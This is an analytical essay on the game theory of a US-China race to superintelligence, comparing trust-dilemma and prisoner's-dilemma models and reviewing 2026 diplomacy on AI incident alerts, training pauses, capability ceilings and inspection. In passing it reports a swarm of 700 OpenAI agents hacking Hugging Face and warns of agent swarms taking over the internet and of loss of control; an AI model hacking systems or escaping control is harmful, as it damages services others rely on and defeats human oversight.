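| **Race** | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Racing is always the better choice when the cost is below about 2.3, the point at which 0.85 − 0.15 × cost = 0.5. Above that, each state does best by copying its rival, which makes this a trust dilemma. Restraint is stable if each state trusts the other, but a mutual race is also stable, because a state that pauses while its rival races still faces the 15% risk and gives up its chance of winning.

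A state can rationally pause without fully trusting its rival. With a cost of 3, it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause too. That threshold falls to 63% with a cost of 4 and 27% with a cost of 10.

### What a state gains by accelerating

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a more general version for RAND. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B for adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by c, which represents dangers such as loss of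 control, misuse and war.

Accelerating pays whatever the rival does if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country's chance of being first falls to 25%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points. Since first place is worth 8 more than second, the expected gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma.

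Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. But they do not estimate A, B or c, so despite its title, their study doesn't establish that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They also assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers.

Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues that accelerating AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. If that benefit outweighed all the dangers, c would be negative and both countries would do best by accelerating together. Abraham and colleagues mention this case but consider it implausible.

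### What changes when the choice repeats

Governments revise their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in each round. If both knew which round was the last, they would race in it, because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back in any earlier round. If they don't know when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can keep them to the baseline pace. AGI weakens that threat because it could arrive in any round and end the game.

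In one version, both countries hold back until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The gain from accelerating is still 2 and c is still 1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country earns the same income at either pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that accelerates first has only that chance of benefiting before its rival reacts. Its expected gain is 0.2, but it loses 1 because AGI will now come from an accelerated programme, so it does better to hold back. If the chance is 60%, the expected gain is 1.2 and accelerating is the better choice. An agreement could therefore hold for years and fail when a breakthrough looked close.

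Restraint is easier to sustain if both countries earn more during development by moving steadily than by sprinting, and harder if the country that accelerates wins customers immediately. Each country must also be able to detect when the other speeds up, or the threat of punishment won't deter acceleration.

A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion about repeated play. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries choose to sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. As in the earlier study, cooperation can become possible when the shared danger is large enough. This can happen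 in Root's model once it includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the states be unequal. The simplified illustration above is a special case of their model, in which each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and becomes fully safe. The outcome depends on four variables:

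- **Capability gap:** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage:** how much a state loses if its rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), much like enmity in the earlier race models.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence:** how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty:** how much luck affects who wins.

Roussel and colleagues describe the last variable, uncertainty, as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas somebody always wins, and uncertainty is 1 divided by decisiveness, so an uncertainty of 0.1 is a decisiveness of 10.

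They find four possible outcomes. Both states race, both pause, they face a trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. With an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner who takes everything, their formulas give these ranges for the cost of catastrophe:

| Outcome | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust dilemma** | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
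| **Leader pauses, laggard races** | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Both pause** | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A leader with a gap of 0.2 wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time, and its victory is safe. Caution is therefore a reasonable choice for the leader when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2 or 3. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the risk unless a catastrophe would be very harmful. The two states could end up making these choices if Washington slowed down for fear of losing control and Beijing saw a chance to overtake it.

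Luck also explains why both states pause when the cost is very high. In the simpler example, a state that pauses while its rival races always loses, so its caution achieves nothing. With luck involved, the pausing state might still win safely, which lowers the risk for everyone. If the uncertainty is doubled to 0.2, each of two equal states pauses whatever the other does once the cost passes about 2.2.

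### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues defend their 15% figure with surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad. In an older survey, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The 15% figure lies between the 5% and 31% estimates but is not itself a survey result.

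The surveys also covered a different risk from the one in the model. Researchers estimated how badly advanced AI might turn out in general, not the extra danger of racing instead of pausing. The model assumes that pausing removes all danger. If a pause left a 5% risk and racing carried 15%, the threshold in the simplified illustration would rise from 2.3 to 3.75.

Changing the risk from racing makes an even larger difference. With equal states and a winner who takes everything, the threshold is 0.5/risk − 1:

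| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Cost above which restraint can be stable |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 15% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 |

Two governments could agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be and still reach opposite conclusions about racing if one put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 30%.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, a declaration by 28 countries at that year's AI summit in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then created. They also cite President Biden's order on safety tests, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence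 in 2025.

The group is more cautious in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. The essay says current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. It mainly argues that a pause could serve a state's own interests, and the model does support that.

### Reasons for racing that are also reasons against it

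People who want the United States to race expect superintelligence to be decisive, and they assume that governments expect this too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival with this expectation would have reason to attack the American project or steal its results. Good security would not solve the problem, because if China could not keep pace by spying, it would have more reason to use force.

A superintelligence that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give a small group of Americans the same advantage over their own country that it gave the United States over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, so a race to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

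Racing can still be rational if a state expects its rival to race. In one example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for America. A government that cares only about survival would build. But it would refrain if it could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, and China would have the same reason to refrain if it thought the same way.

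Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. In their table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The payoffs for when only one state races seem to be transposed, because read in the usual order, they would make cooperation best whatever the rival did. Swapping them fits the text, and gives 2 to the state that races and 0 to the one that holds back. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so. Inspections could then support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

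The argument works best against someone who accepts its premise that states are mainly concerned with their own survival. A government that wanted to dominate others might put a much higher value on winning alone. Someone could also accept that superintelligence would be decisive but think the risk of losing control is tiny. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

### The August 2026 essay

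*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published in August 2026, makes a similar case with simpler mathematics. In its model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence, and losing the race is as bad as winning is good. The race becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + d), where d is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the gain from winning. This threshold is 50% if the loss and the gain are equally large, 10% if the loss is 9 times as large, and 1% if it is 99 times as large.

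At a 10% risk, Roussel and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 4 for equal states when luck plays almost no part, while the essay gives 9. Roussel and colleagues measure catastrophe relative to losing the race safely, and the essay measures it relative to a world in which nobody has won. The two models give the same answer once they are converted to the same scale.

The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that fear of catastrophe could not deter states unless its chance was "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the stronger objection that any agreement would be unstable, because each side could gain a decisive lead by breaking it and would fear that the other might. Mathematically, if a catastrophe would be bad enough, a state has no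 incentive to cheat a trustworthy rival, but it would still fear being cheated.

The essay's evidence about beliefs comes mostly from people who run companies. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have said it isn't zero. Those estimates aren't evidence of what the two governments believe. One reader of the essay also pointed out that a leader's interests may differ from the state's. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing could gain personally from building it soon.

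### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about large dangers. His model starts near the end of the race, when a state must decide whether to deploy its AGI before its rival does. The first to deploy pays the cost of building the system and takes the prize if it is safe. A catastrophe harms both states equally.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, building the system costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state loses 500 in a catastrophe. A state that deploys expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. A state that lets its rival deploy an equally risky system expects −0.2 × 500 = −100. Deploying is better by 70, even though the state expects to be worse off than if neither had deployed. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

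If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 500, deploying yields −130 and waiting yields −200, so deploying is still better by 70. The greater danger lowers both figures equally because waiting does nothing to reduce it. Tan concludes that even an extreme shared danger will not stop the race, whereas in a nuclear standoff a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive.

If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the danger no longer cancels out and instead adds to the pressure to deploy. In this example, a state that considers the rival's system only 70% safe expects −150 if it waits, so deploying is better by 120. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so those who worry most about AI, and trust only themselves to build it, may race hardest. Conversely, a government that learned its rival's system was safer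 would have less reason to rush.

Tan thinks sharing the prize would help more than a voluntary pause. In this example, restoring the timing that is best for both states together would require giving the follower about 48% of the prize. He also proposes making the first to deploy an uncertified system forfeit a deposit, but the full deposit would be twice one state's loss from the catastrophe, an amount Tan admits nobody could pay.

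The result depends on treating the rival's deployment as certain. In the example, each state gets 0 if neither deploys and −30 if it deploys alone, so neither would want to deploy if it trusted the other not to. The suicide region is therefore a trust dilemma in which neither state trusts the other. Tan accepts part of this when he compares his model with the one by Abraham and colleagues, who study countries that can still choose whether to race. But he dismisses voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, even though an agreement in a trust dilemma only has to change what each side expects the other to do.

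According to a policy version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, both Washington and Beijing already understand that the technology is unsafe and race because they fear each other more. The mathematics does not support so strong a claim. Some officials in both countries take loss of control seriously, but neither government behaves as if it has concluded that deploying its next system would do more harm than good.

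The models also differ on what would happen after a serious but limited AI accident. Tan expects little restraint, because a higher estimate of the danger would cancel out or, through the saviour premium, even hasten deployment. The models of Abraham, Roussel and their colleagues imply that the same accident could move the two states from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. These models are more relevant if the accident comes early, while both governments can still slow down without assuming that the other is about to deploy.

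### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back while its rival races. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this with a game about self-improving AI. For illustration, suppose a side gains 1 by racing but also creates a risk that lowers everyone's payoff by r. If the risks add up and r is 0.75, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A side that races alone gets 0.25, more than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint, but if both race, each gets −0.5. If r is 1.5, racing is a mistake whatever the other side does. But if the second racer adds no further risk, the same r of 1.5 produces a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by racing only if the other races, because holding back would not reduce the harm it suffers.

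How much better winning is than losing matters as much as the danger. In the simplified illustration, losing safely is worth nothing. If it were worth 0.3, perhaps because the loser still got good medicines and kept its independence, the threshold would fall from 2.3 to 1.3. If it were worth 0.7, restraint could be stable even if a catastrophe were worth zero, the value originally given to losing safely. People who expect the first superintelligence to determine which state dominates the century therefore tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, unless they also expect it to be very dangerous. The earlier discussion of nuclear deterrence and slow military adoption suggests that the evidence for a decisive lead is weak.

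The two countries' behaviour does not show which game they are in, because a mutual race is a stable outcome of both games. Similarly, many people are building AI very fast, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not prove that speed is in their interest. She warns that assuming it is can become an excuse for imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination.

A government must also judge what its rival believes. A reader of the KU Leuven essay argued that China is not racing to superintelligence. If so, Beijing values winning less than most of the models assume and may be easier to reassure than Washington thinks. But American officials would act differently only if they believed this.

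Two states that both fear catastrophe may still race if neither knows that the other shares its fear. Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the harm from catastrophe at 4, so each would pause if it thought the other was at least 63% likely to pause. But each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other puts the harm at only 1 and will race regardless. Each can then be at most 60% confident that the other will pause, so both race, although each would have paused if it had known what the other believed.

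## How fear of falling behind limits cooperation on safety

If two governments both fear a catastrophe but don't know that the other fears it too, they can tell each other. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and their presidents raised it at three summits in 2026. By December the two governments had agreed in writing to keep talking and to set up a way to warn each other about accidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its laboratories may build. Fear of falling behind is part of the reason, and it discourages such limits in at least five ways.

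### Who would gain more

A state may turn down a deal that would make it safer if the deal would help its rival more. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state judges a deal by:

own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much a state worries about its rival gaining more than it does. Suppose the United States and China could share a method for finding dangerous hacking skills in new models, and it would prevent damage worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China. The United States values the deal at its own gain minus k times the difference between the two gains, which is 1. If k is 1, the deal is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and the United States accepts. If k is 3, the deal is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the United States refuses, although the method would have protected American hospitals too.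 A state accepts a measure that helps both sides equally whatever k is, because there is no difference to subtract.

President Trump's choices at the White House summit in September 2026 fit this fairly well. He agreed to an alert system for AI incidents, which would not affect the American lead. But he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, adds that Trump would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Trump dislikes regulating business in general, so the rivalry was probably not his only reason. But identical rules for both countries would not necessarily have reduced the American lead, so his answer makes most sense if he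 expected Americans to follow them more faithfully than the Chinese would.

### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

The weaker side worries that a safety proposal is really meant to keep it weak. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down, and he accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. But in the same essay he called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

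Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. He said all parties should work together instead. The state newspaper Global Times had already dismissed the essay in an editorial, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. They quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who says China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

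These are reasonable objections to Amodei's package, though they don't address his warning about the agents. Suppose the American lead is four months, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and they agree to stop frontier training for six months. If both keep the agreement, China remains four months behind. If only the American laboratories keep it, China finishes two months ahead. If only the Chinese laboratories keep it, China finishes ten months behind. An official in either capital who distrusts the other can therefore fear losing ground by pausing. Amodei's version was worse for China than this example because the chip restrictions would have continued during the pause.

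Washington had not proposed the slowdown either. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI and said the United States was ahead. Beijing was rejecting a plan from a company that had argued for a wider American lead, and it may have welcomed a proposal that was so easy to criticize.

An invitation to talk can itself arouse suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and expected the United States to tighten its controls anyway.

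### Safety work that gives secrets away

Some American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting them off without a code. In the early 1990s China asked for information that would help it build its own locks. Better locks on Chinese bombs would have made Americans safer too, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about American weapon designs.

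An AI laboratory that shares its safety methods may also help a rival build more capable systems. For example, explaining how it keeps an agent under control for a week might teach the rival how to build an agent that can work for a week. Before the first official US-China talks on AI in 2024, American officials told reporters that they were not offering China any technical collaboration or joint research on frontier AI. This protected American secrets, but it also ruled out much of what engineers from the two countries could usefully have discussed.

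### China as an argument against regulation

American companies and politicians often say that safety rules would hand the lead to China. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, after China's DeepSeek had released R1, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. In March 2025 OpenAI had also cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect its use of copyrighted material for training.

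Lawmakers do not always accept the argument that AI regulation would make the country fall behind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although some supporters had said the ban would help the United States beat China. But that December Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considered burdensome, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries.

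The argument that safety rules would help China catch up is stronger for some rules than for others. If a government tests a finished model for 30 days, the company loses a month of sales but can keep building the next model. A rule that stopped training for 30 days would delay the company's progress by a month, and several such rules could use up much of the American lead. People who make the argument seldom distinguish between these two kinds of rules. They also tend to leave out that China already requires developers to register models before release.

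Domestic talk of winning an AI race also limits what a government can offer abroad. A president who has told voters that "whoever wins AI, wins" would find it awkward to return from a summit with an agreement to slow down. Chinese officials who favour stricter safety rules may face a similar argument about competing with the United States, though mostly in private.

### Talks tied to trade and chips

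Governments also break off talks on one issue to punish each other for actions on another. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over US weapons sales to Taiwan.

AI talks are exposed to this because the same people handle both AI and trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the trade-war truce, also negotiated the AI dialogue with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the September summit's results, after tariffs and drugs. In November the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the presidents met again, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

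If the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could too, but the link between them can also help. Leaders who want a summit to look successful need something to announce, and an AI dialogue is easy to agree to. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Chen said the two governments might begin with something even easier, such as farm trade, and use it to build trust.

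### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official record is short enough to set out in full.

| Meeting | Written down | Only said | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Two separate accounts and no joint statement | The details, in private | One day of talks |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further of substance | Nothing outsiders can check |
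| **Beijing, May 2026** | No formal arrangement | The two governments would start AI talks | Officials met in New York in September |
| **Washington, September 2026** | An AI dialogue with a session in November, and a channel for AI incidents | The channel would cover threats to national security | No public sign that the channel has opened |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | In China's account, Xi's call to keep AI under human control | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | No published rules or procedures |

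The chip dispute took up part of the only meeting, in Geneva. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions. The two governments discussed a second round that August but did not hold one before President Biden left office.

The Lima statement by Biden and Xi is the clearest commitment in the table, since both governments published the same point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been US policy since 2022, but it was a change for China, which had declined to endorse a declaration with similar language at a conference in Seoul two months before the Lima statement. The promise was also easy to make, because no leader wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. It does not cover AI that picks targets or advises the person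 who decides.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 began the current round of US-China diplomacy on AI, but accounts differ on how much he and Xi settled there. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, says they agreed to start new talks, while Lim and Kok say they discussed the idea but did not formalise it. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. The leaders met against a hostile background that included a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with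 Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

The September agreement followed even sharper accusations. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called this groundless. Twelve days later Bessent announced that the two governments had established the dialogue, so this level of mistrust evidently did not prevent an agreement that required little of either side.

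The two governments used different terms for the subject of their talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's list calls it AI throughout. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", which was largely accurate.

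After Shenzhen, the most important result appeared only in a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision that uses AI. He later said in the same interview that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions. The first would seem to forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile automatically, which some navies already allow. The second would allow AI to do almost anything without a human, short of starting a major operation.

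China's summary, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how it would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

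This record includes examples of all five ways in which fear limits cooperation, but five meetings are too few to tell how much each of these ways mattered. No official AI talks took place in the 18 months between the Lima and Beijing meetings, but that period also included a change of president and a trade war.

### When a rival's accident is also a threat

Fear can also lead rivals to cooperate. If an American laboratory lost control of a system that spread through the world's networks, Chinese hospitals would be in danger, so Beijing would want the laboratory to be careful even if it would welcome the laboratory's commercial failure. In Grieco's formula, both sides gain from preventing such an accident, and if they gain about equally, concern about who gains more disappears.

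The Chernobyl disaster led rival governments to cooperate on nuclear safety. In April 1986 a Soviet reactor exploded, and Moscow said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Five months later the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still building nuclear weapons against each other, both signed a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders.

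AI has not had a disaster like Chernobyl, but there were warnings in 2026. Chow reports that concern about AI rose at high levels in both countries after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the presidents took up AI talks the following month. The timing suggests that fear helped to revive the talks, though both presidents also wanted calmer relations for other reasons, which may also explain them. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models there, so an American company's mistake affected a service that its Chinese competitors depend on.

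Criminals are a shared problem too. A thief could use an open-weight Chinese model against an American bank or a Chinese one. American and Chinese police already work together against telephone and online fraud, and Xi praised that cooperation in Shenzhen. The two countries could extend it to cover gangs that use AI, even if they haven't settled which of them leads in the technology.

The same danger can also be a reason to compete harder. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lead helps defenders find flaws first, but it doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded a Chinese model. For that, Washington needs Chinese laboratories to build better safeguards, which they are more likely to do if someone is talking to them.

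Talks are also a way to gather information about a rival, which has little to do with cooperation. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that dialogue is how Washington gets "visibility" into Chinese AI, including its failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument could help persuade a suspicious Congress to support talks, but the South China Morning Post published it, and it gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say very little when they meet the Americans.

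### The incident channel and other measures

The measures under discussion differ in how much trust they need.

| Measure | What a state reveals | What it loses if its rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident alerts** | That something went wrong | A warning it would not have had anyway |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | How it looks for dangers | Some know-how |
| **Limits on training** | Where its chips are and what they are doing | Possibly its lead |

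An alert system requires the least trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the two sides need not trust each other first, only recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He suggested naming contacts, classifying incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures, so that each side could quickly find out what had happened and whether the other had done it deliberately.

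A phone call alone is weak evidence that an incident was an accident, because an attacker can also call and claim it was. Suppose that when software from an American laboratory damages Chinese power stations, Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to call after 90% of accidents, but also after 45% of attacks. A call then raises the chance of an accident only from 50% to 67%. If the caller also explains how to stop the software, which an attacker would do perhaps 5% of the time, the chance rises to 95%. Calls would therefore be much more useful if engineers used them to pass on technical details as well as assurances.

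A crisis hotline also works only if the other side answers. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The causes were more political than technical. A Chinese official who answers right away may have to speak before the leadership has decided what to say.

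Bessent gave no start date for the new channel in his speech of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The Hugging Face hack, for example, did not threaten China's security directly, so Washington might have kept quiet about it, even though an early warning would have let Chinese laboratories check their files. The American government would probably have learned of the hack from a company, and Lim and Kok observe that companies have no part in the plan so far.

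Sending an alert is harder than receiving one because it exposes a weakness to a rival. A government would be most tempted to hide an accident involving a secret model, since reporting it would reveal that the model exists. Such an accident might also be the one a rival most needs to be warned about.

Bessent also expects the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, which requires a little more trust. A laboratory can describe how it checks whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon and still withhold its own models' results. But it would have to keep some tests private, because developers could train on them and because a realistic hacking test may contain unpatched software vulnerabilities.

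Limits on training require the most trust, because a state that kept them while its rival cheated could lose its lead or any hope of catching up. Even in a trust dilemma, where both states would rather cooperate than race, each would want to see what the other's computers were doing. States can set up a system for alerting each other to accidents without such evidence. If each side honestly reports a few embarrassing accidents, the other has a better reason to believe its next promise.

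### The companies' offers of November 30

American companies have so far made the most concrete offers of restraint. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

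In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped. By the same reasoning, the delay barely reduces the United States' lead over China. It gives Beijing hardly any evidence that Americans will accept a real disadvantage for the sake of safety, although it shows that a leading company can wait a few weeks without disaster.

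OpenAI's proposal was more ambitious and less definite. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

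OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, or how well it predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower figures. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error and can improve their work without improving their predictions.

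Beijing does not seem to have answered either proposal in the first few days. In September it objected to staying behind. A pause would freeze the gap, whereas a ceiling would stop the leader first and let the laggard catch up. Suppose the best American model reaches the ceiling in March and needs six months to show that it is safe. A Chinese laboratory four months behind would reach the ceiling in July. China might therefore find a ceiling easier to accept than a pause, though its laboratories would still have to believe that OpenAI had stopped there. An American president who wants to preserve the lead would find a ceiling harder to accept.

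### Why checking can reveal too much

To check a limit on training, each country would have to give the other some access to its laboratories. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals often can't agree on how much, because enough access to catch cheating may also let inspectors learn things that would help their own side in a war.

The damage a state suffers by opening its facilities to inspectors can prevent an agreement that both sides want. In a simplified example, each state values an agreement at 10. A state that cheats gains 6 if inspectors miss it and loses 4 if they catch it, and inspectors who see 60% of its facilities have a 60% chance of catching it. The average gain from cheating is then 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so showing 60% is just enough to deter it. If showing everything would do damage worth 10, showing 60% does damage worth 6,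 and the agreement is still worthwhile. If showing everything would do damage worth 20, showing 60% does damage worth 12, which is more than the agreement is worth, so both states refuse it even though neither intended to cheat.

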